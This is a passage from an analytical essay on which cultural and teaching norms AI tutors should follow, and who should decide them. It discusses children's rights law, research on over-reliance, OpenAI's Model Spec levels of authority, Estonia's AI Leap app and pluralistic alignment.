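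Chan's account gives a tutor a reason to explain local norms as well as follow them. A student who is told only not to contradict her teacher can obey but has nothing to reflect on. She can decide whether she agrees if the tutor also explains that asking him privately lets him correct himself without embarrassment.

### What states have agreed

The Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United Nations adopted in 1989, addresses both kinds of learner autonomy. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it.

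| Article | What it provides | What it suggests for a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Parents may guide a child in a way that fits her "evolving capacities" | Give older students more say |
| 12 | A child can express her views on matters that affect her, and adults must give them due weight | Let her say how she wants to learn |
| 13 | A child can seek and receive information and ideas of all kinds, within certain legal limits | Don't hide the right answer to protect a teacher |
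| 29 | Education should develop her abilities fully, prepare her for life in a free society, and develop respect for her parents and culture | Teach her to judge, and to disagree respectfully |

Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires adults to take a child's wishes seriously, but they don't have to obey them. A tutor could therefore withhold an answer from a ten-year-old who wants one, as long as her preference can affect how it teaches. Article 29 lists both respect for parents and preparation for life in a free society as aims of education, so states that ratified the Convention can't treat either as a foreign idea. In 2001, the committee that monitors the Convention included critical thinking among the basic skills every child should learn.

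Countries agree less on children's rights than the number of ratifications of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child suggests. When Singapore joined in 1995, it declared that children would exercise their rights under articles 12 to 17 with respect for the authority of parents and schools, and in line with the country's customs. The Convention also covers only people under 18, and its obligations fall on states, not directly on technology companies.

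### Deferring to the tutor

A student who rarely questions teachers may also accept whatever an AI tutor tells her. But if she defers to her teacher because she wants to become more like him, as in Jin Li's account of Confucian learning, she may not defer to a chatbot. People may also defer to a teacher in public to avoid embarrassing him while doubting him in private. Whether a student accepts or questions an AI tutor's mistake may therefore depend on why she defers to teachers.

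Some evidence suggests that people in interdependent cultures go along with mistakes more often. Hernandez and Iyengar cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which participants from these cultures conformed more when they judged the length of lines after others had given a wrong answer. But they were agreeing with a group in the same room, which is very different from believing a chatbot at home.

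For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% said they were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Many emerging economies have high power distance scores, but they also differ from advanced economies in age, income and how much people expect to gain from AI, which could also explain the gap. Higher trust is a problem only if it exceeds what the system's reliability justifies.

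*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) comes closer to measuring over-reliance, with an experiment in five languages. Speakers of all five relied heavily on answers that a model expressed confidently. Their reliance varied more when the model sounded unsure, and Japanese speakers relied on uncertain answers significantly more than English speakers did, perhaps because hedges in Japanese are often simply polite. A tutor that translates "I think" word for word may therefore fail to warn a Japanese student that it could be wrong. The study compared languages and didn't test whether people who defer to teachers also defer to AI.

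A student's prior knowledge may matter more than her culture. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) showed 102 physics students several answers to each of three questions. The students thought ChatGPT had written all the answers, but the researchers had written one correct answer to each question, and the real ChatGPT answers were all flawed. Students rated the correct answer best on the easier questions, but on a hard question about an unfamiliar topic, they rated a flawed answer just as highly. A student usually asks a tutor about things she doesn't understand yet, which is when she is most likely to miss its mistakes.

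Teaching students to distrust the tutor in general would not solve this. Suppose a tutor is right on 95 of 100 questions. A student who accepts every answer gets 5 wrong. A second student rejects 20 answers at random and substitutes her own, which are right half the time. She gets about 14 wrong, 4 among the 80 answers she accepted and 10 among her own. A third student checks the 20 answers that look most doubtful, corrects 4 of the 5 mistakes, and gets 1 wrong. The second and third students both defer to the tutor on 80 questions, but the third is better at judging when not to defer.

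Researchers could test whether students who defer to teachers also defer to an AI tutor. They could ask students in several countries how willing they are to question a teacher, then have a tutor make a few deliberate mistakes and correct them afterwards. If the students who defer to teachers miss more of the mistakes than equally knowledgeable classmates, a tutor that follows deferential norms would need to do more to encourage students to check its answers.

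The tutor can do this without competing with the teacher. It could suggest that the physics student lay a small piece of paper flat on a heavy book and drop the book. The book pushes the air out of the way, so the paper falls with it.

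## Who decides now, and which norms should be the default?

Companies write the rules of precedence that determine who gets to decide whether a tutor suggests an experiment like that one or just gives the student the answer.

### Five levels of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions at five levels, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. The October 2025 edition explains the levels (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz found the ranking fundamentally unchanged in October 2026. The tutoring examples in the table are hypothetical.

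| Level | Who gives the instruction | Who can override it | Example in tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nobody | Don't help a chemistry student build a bomb |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI | Apply extra safeguards for a 15-year-old |
| Developer | The company or school that sets up the tutor | OpenAI | "Don't solve homework problems" |
| User | The student | OpenAI or the developer | "Explain it without asking me anything" |
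| Guideline | OpenAI | Anyone, even by implication | Use a patient tone |

OpenAI also sets some defaults at the developer and user levels. Changing one of these takes an explicit instruction, but a hint is enough to change a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear.

A teaching style's level of authority depends on who asks for it. If nobody has asked the tutor to pose questions before explaining, that habit works like a guideline, and the student can change it with a request or perhaps just by sounding impatient. If a school writes "ask before you explain" into the tutor's system instructions, the habit has the developer's authority, and the student can't turn it off unless the school lets her. Bluntness works the same way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to "roast"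 them, a request that should generally outrank the default against abuse. A student who wants brutal comments on her essay should therefore get them, unless the developer has ruled them out.

According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 edition added two defaults that matter for tutoring. Models should support human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and they should follow relevant social norms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A teacher's mistake is often such a situation, since even study mode's detailed instructions don't mention one.

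In a school where students don't contradict teachers, the two defaults can conflict. Supporting the physics student's agency means helping her test her teacher's claim, while following the school's norms means not encouraging her to challenge him. A tutor can often do both by explaining the physics and suggesting that she ask him in private. When it can't, the school or the student can decide which default takes priority. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules remain defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck, though the company still decides.

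OpenAI limits its own localization more strictly than it limits its customers'. It promises that localization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. It encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same limit, but doesn't require it. Mowshowitz reports that the document's red-line principles, which include this promise, did not change in 2026. A ministry that buys ChatGPT for its schools may therefore adapt it more deeply than OpenAI adapts the version students use at home, as long as the ministry follows OpenAI's hard rules and usage policies.

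### What Estonia changed

Estonia has used this freedom, but not to make its tutor more deferential. The president's Digital Council and the education ministry developed AI Leap, a national program for upper secondary schools, with help from technology entrepreneurs, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the ministry, Estonian university researchers and OpenAI then adapted ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities.

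The biggest change is that the app holds back answers. Ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay on Greek gods when a student asks for one, but according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that if a student asks about the chemical properties of metals, the app may ask what she already knows or whether she can think of a metal that shows reactivity.

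Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the app's behavior, and the team keeps testing the app against them and adjusting it. Apolitical describes five of them. The app should help students plan, prompt them to catch their own mistakes, ask them to explain their reasoning, reassure them that confusion is part of learning, and suggest ways to practise in a new setting. None of these five covers what the app should do when a teacher has made a mistake.

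Other changes are more specific to Estonia. The app keeps its replies short and writes only in Estonian, except in language lessons. It can direct a student in distress to Estonian support services. A new law treats students' conversations with AI as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's explicit consent. This matters to a student who uses the tutor to avoid embarrassment, or to ask whether her teacher is wrong.

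Plantera reports in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer* that Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, calls Estonia's education system "very knowledge-heavy". The app therefore puts more emphasis than Estonian classrooms do on learning skills, such as thinking about one's own thinking. So a national preset can be meant to change a country's teaching norms rather than follow them. The app also favors questions, as OpenAI's study mode does, perhaps because experts in both countries reached the same conclusion or started from the same research.

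The state has less control over accuracy than over style. When Irish politicians asked about quality control, AI Leap's chief operations officer, Laura Kalda, replied, "We don't control the answers." The program teaches students to check them.

Teachers in Estonia received premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts from August 2025. Students had to wait until late January 2026 because the country first had to change the law. Apolitical reports that 7,700 students had activated accounts by March 2026 and that just under half of them used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five of the program's roughly 20,000 students. In May, OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, but that figure probably counts everyone with access.

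AI Leap is nevertheless expanding across general and vocational education this school year, according to a November 2026 notice in Eurydice's *AI Leap Initiative*. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomized trial of whether the app helps students learn, with results due by the end of 2026. AI Leap has also published an overview of an independent risk analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which covers school culture and human relationships as well as technology.

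### Jordan and Kazakhstan

OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries in January to bring its products into national education systems. Governments can customize the tools to support "local learning priorities". The first group includes Estonia, Jordan and Kazakhstan, and Singapore joined in May.

Jordan has by far the largest of these deployments. Its AI education assistant, Siraj, is part of an initiative led by the country's National Council for Future Technology. By May 2026, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers had "engaged" with Siraj, which could mean anything from sending one message to using it daily.

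The published figures for Kazakhstan are about educators. More than 84,000 had completed AI training by May 2026, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, about 34 each. Students may therefore mostly encounter the model through lessons their teachers prepare with it, which gives teachers a chance to remove anything that doesn't suit the class.

All these numbers come from OpenAI, and the fact that a million students have used a tutor doesn't show which teaching norms it follows. OpenAI's report doesn't include the system instructions for either country. It also doesn't state whether Siraj tends to ask questions or give explanations, how it corrects mistakes, or what it does when a student's teacher is wrong.

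### What students, parents and teachers want

Estonian students have had mixed reactions to their app. In 2025, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that students didn't want to use it. Ministry official Riin Saadjärv says in The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* that students "didn't like it at all" at first, because they were used to quick answers. But after a trial in ten schools that autumn, Visak said that students enjoyed and trusted the app more. According to Apolitical, they also liked getting questions instead of answers.

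Students may have changed their minds once they tried it. They may also have been polite to the people asking, since the favorable reports come from the program itself. The modest number of weekly users suggests that many students don't like it enough to choose it over an ordinary chatbot, though some may just have had trouble getting started. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in an Estonian teachers' newspaper, draws on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. Its author was most surprised by the gap between schools, because people at some couldn't even create an account.

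Parents' views are harder to find. For *Teachers, Parents, and Students' Perspectives on Integrating Generative AI into Elementary Literacy Education* (2024), Ariel Han and colleagues held a workshop with 12 families and interviewed 16 teachers. The families and teachers saw benefits in quick, personal feedback but worried about children losing control over their own writing. Han and colleagues recommend having adults oversee the AI and letting students customize it. Those recommendations can conflict, because a child may ask different questions if her parents can read them.

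Teachers also disagree with each other, as the experiment with 41 university instructors showed. This research gives designers a reason to let people try a tutor before asking what they want from it. It helps much less with deference, because people who say they like questions haven't said whether a tutor should contradict their teacher.

### One default for everyone

If every student starts with the same tutor, researchers in Lagos and Lyon can test the same behavior, and a fix that helps students in one city also helps students in the other. Students in small countries may gain the most, because a company is unlikely to test an Estonian or Maltese style as thoroughly as its main one. Designers can also base the tutor on learning research, which is a better guide than their own taste.

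But that research doesn't settle most of the four norms, including how bluntly to correct students and how to talk about their teachers. A company will probably fill those gaps with its home country's habits, and the resulting norms could look scientific even where the research doesn't address them.

A defender of the single default can reply by limiting it to three norms. The tutor would let students try, explain when they need it, and be truthful about what is right and wrong. Everything else would be easy to change. This is a sensible starting point when the tutor knows nothing about a student, but a defender who takes this position also concedes that learning research can't determine the rest of the tutor's manner.

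### A preset for each country

Governments already decide what many schools teach and test, and voters can replace a democratic government but not OpenAI's management. Visak argues that if countries don't steer AI in education, private companies will do it for them. A government can also obtain terms that no student could get alone. For example, OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on Estonian students' data and to keep it in government-approved data centers.

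But some governments don't answer to voters, and one that wants obedient citizens could order a tutor that discourages questions. Even a well-meaning government has to choose for people who disagree with each other. If 70% of a country's million students prefer explanations, a fixed preset that explains everything gives the other 300,000 a style they don't want.

A preset can include a switch, and if a third of those 300,000 students used it, the number with the wrong style would fall to 200,000. Supporters can add that every national curriculum disappoints some students, yet few people want to abolish curricula. This comparison works well for exam content and emergency numbers, which students in a country share, but less well for tone or questioning, because two neighbors can have a blunt tutor and a gentle one without inconveniencing each other.

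### The school's or the teacher's choice

A teacher knows things about a class that a ministry doesn't, such as who gave up last week and which method comes next. If the tutor follows the teacher's plan, a student won't have to learn two ways of setting out the same sum. The trial of instructor-designed tools at 19 universities also gives some support for letting teachers decide.

A teacher who controls the tutor has a conflict of interest when the dispute is about his own mistake. The physics teacher could tell the tutor to support whatever he says in class, and his students might never find out. Few teachers would do this deliberately, but an innocent instruction to "follow my notes" would have the same effect if the notes were wrong. Leaving everything to schools would also make the tutor depend on whether anyone there has the time and skill to set it up, which the Estonian interviews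 suggest is a problem.

The conflict of interest is manageable if teachers control how the tutor teaches but not what it presents as fact. A teacher could choose the notation, decide when the tutor gives solutions, and ask for more or fewer questions. The tutor would still tell students when the notes were wrong, and it could send the teacher a general warning without naming anyone who had asked. OpenAI's promise about localization doesn't guarantee this protection in school subscriptions, so a school or ministry would have to adopt the rule itself.

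### The learner's choice

The student could decide, since she is the one who uses the tutor and she knows her own preferences better than anyone who knows only her nationality. If she disagrees with the customs around her, she wouldn't have to persuade her classmates or a ministry first. OpenAI leans towards this answer, and wrote in 2025 that it puts as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to give users control and avoid paternalism.

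Students sometimes misjudge what helps them, as the Harvard physics students did. Children also have an interest in learning to judge for themselves, which gives adults some reason to limit their choices. A free choice also favors confident students, because others may keep the company's default.

A tutor could teach one topic with questions and another with an explanation, ask the student which style she wants next, and ask again a month later. She might still choose badly, but she could find out and change her mind. A school could restrict younger students to styles that make them attempt each problem, then give them more freedom as they grow older.

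### Inference from the student's behavior

Instead of offering a menu, a tutor could adapt to what the student does. It might explain more to someone who keeps asking for explanations and argue more with someone who argues back. This would help students who never open the settings, and the tutor wouldn't need to guess anything from their country. The Model Spec allows this because it lets cues in a conversation change a guideline. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 edition has several new pages on context that tell the model to adapt to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it.

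The same behavior can have several causes, though. A student who never objects may agree with the tutor, feel shy, or find it tiring to argue in a second language. The tutor may also contribute to her silence. If it stops inviting objections because she hasn't made any, she will probably become even less likely to object.

Even fairly accurate guesses can be wrong about many students. Suppose 25 of 100 students want explanations first, and the tutor correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of the others. It will identify 20 of the 25 but misclassify 15 of the other 75. Of the 35 students who then get explanations first, 15 (43%) don't want them first.

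Asking the learner would correct most of these mistakes. The tutor could write, "I've been explaining first. Would you like to try the next one yourself?" This fits the October 2026 Spec, which warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may help a user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has made. It can instead use what it infers to choose a useful moment to offer her the choice.

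### The falling ball again

The five answers could lead to the following replies when the physics student asks what to write on her test.

| Who or what decides | What the tutor might do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One global default | Ask for her prediction, then explain why both balls land together | The questions annoy her the night before a test |
| A government's preset | Use questions, as in Estonia, or send her back to her teacher | The preset protects teachers from correction |
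| The school or teacher | Give the right answer and refer the disagreement to the teacher | His instructions make the tutor repeat his mistake |
| The learner | Write "They land together" and stop | She doesn't learn why, or that she may lose the mark |
| Inference from behavior | Keep it short because she seems rushed, or be gentle because she seems to trust him | It misreads her and never asks |

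Any of these arrangements can produce the reply that is both deferential and honest, but none guarantees it. Someone also has to stop whoever decides the tutor's manner from changing the physics it teaches.

### Who speaks for a culture?

Following local norms requires someone to say what they are. A ministry will consult officials and experts, a survey of teachers will reflect teachers' norms, and a company may ask whichever local partner responds. A developer who studies only classroom customs will miss the students who dislike them, as many students in Littlewood's survey did.

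People with authority also have an interest in describing their culture as respectful of authority. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen criticized the use of "Asian values" to defend authoritarian governments, and argued that officials and religious leaders have no monopoly on interpreting a culture. The philosopher Uma Narayan warned in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998) that outsiders who want to respect a culture may mistake the values of its dominant members for everyone's.

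The Estonian app's language rule shows that whether a tutor respects local norms can depend on whether "local" means the country, the town or the student's family. More than a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, and the government is moving all schools to teaching in Estonian. The rule supports that policy and helps a small language survive alongside English. But a student who would understand a physics explanation better in Russian can't get one from the app.

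Better consultation would help. A developer could ask students separately from teachers, include minorities, and publish the disagreements as well as the average. But consultation can't produce a single answer if people don't agree, and a student who wants her tutor to argue with her should be able to have that even if most of the people consulted don't want it.

When a student dissents, a tutor can treat local norms as information rather than instructions. It can tell the physics student that contradicting her teacher in public may embarrass him and have consequences for her, and then help her with whatever she decides to do. In their private conversation, where ignoring her classmates' customs affects no one else, it can let her dispute every line. A student in a country where teachers encourage debate deserves the same freedom to say she would rather listen.

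This approach protects a dissenting student only if the conversation stays private. Under Estonia's law, she can ask whether her teacher is wrong without telling him. If a school reads its students' conversations, the tutor should tell her so before she asks.

### Rights below, local choices above

The five answers can be combined. A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) proposes letting communities adjust a model's behavior, as long as no local setting takes away a minimum set of universal rights.

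For a tutor, the minimum standards might include a student's right to find out whether her answer is correct and to have some say in how she learns. Both fit the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A country could then choose the language and curriculum, a school could decide when students get solutions, and a student could ask for a blunter tone. None of them could have the tutor hide a mistake to protect a teacher.

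A critic could object that universal rights also have to be interpreted, usually by powerful countries and companies. Singapore's declaration on joining the Convention shows that a state can accept the text and still dispute its meaning. A short list of minimum standards reduces this problem because it leaves less to dispute, and few societies openly defend teaching children false physics. But it also leaves much undecided, including whether the tutor should ask questions or give explanations, so the tutor still needs a default for students who express no preference.

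The Model Spec already has a floor of rules that can't be overridden and allows other behavior to be adjusted, but its floor is mainly meant to prevent serious harm. The floor doesn't include objectivity, which an explicit instruction can override. A rights floor for tutors would prevent developers from overriding a tutor's duty to tell students the truth about their work, except in cases such as a game in which the student knows the tutor is making deliberate mistakes.

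Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, address the steering. Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to serve people with different values instead of a single average person, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable.
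- Steerable pluralism: the model can adopt a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
- Distributional pluralism: the model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a given population.

An Overton tutor would suit the question of what the physics student should do about her teacher. It could mention that she can ask him before the test, write the correct answer and explain it, or raise the matter afterwards. It shouldn't treat the physics the same way, because "the heavier ball" isn't a reasonable answer for a vacuum, however many people believe it. A tutor that always listed several options would also tire a student who wanted one clear recommendation.

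Presets, school instructions and student settings all depend on the model being steerable. Steerability doesn't settle who should steer, so the choice among the five answers remains. It also requires the model to have an accurate idea of the perspective it adopts, and the audit of 55 countries gives reason to doubt that naming a country is enough.

Distributional pluralism could treat a single student badly. If 60 of every 100 teachers in her country would tell her to trust her teacher and 40 would explain the mistake, a tutor that matched them would explain it only 40% of the time. Distributional pluralism makes more sense for an evaluator who wants to simulate many teachers. Sorensen and colleagues point to evidence that standard alignment methods may reduce this variety, which would fit the audit's finding that models often gave identical answers in all ten runs.

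A rights floor and a steerable tutor would work together in the physics student's case. The floor would require the tutor to tell her that the balls land together, and her school could have it suggest that she speak to her teacher privately. She could still ask for a one-line answer. To check that a national tutor such as Siraj met the floor, an inspector would need its system instructions and enough test conversations to see whether it followed them.
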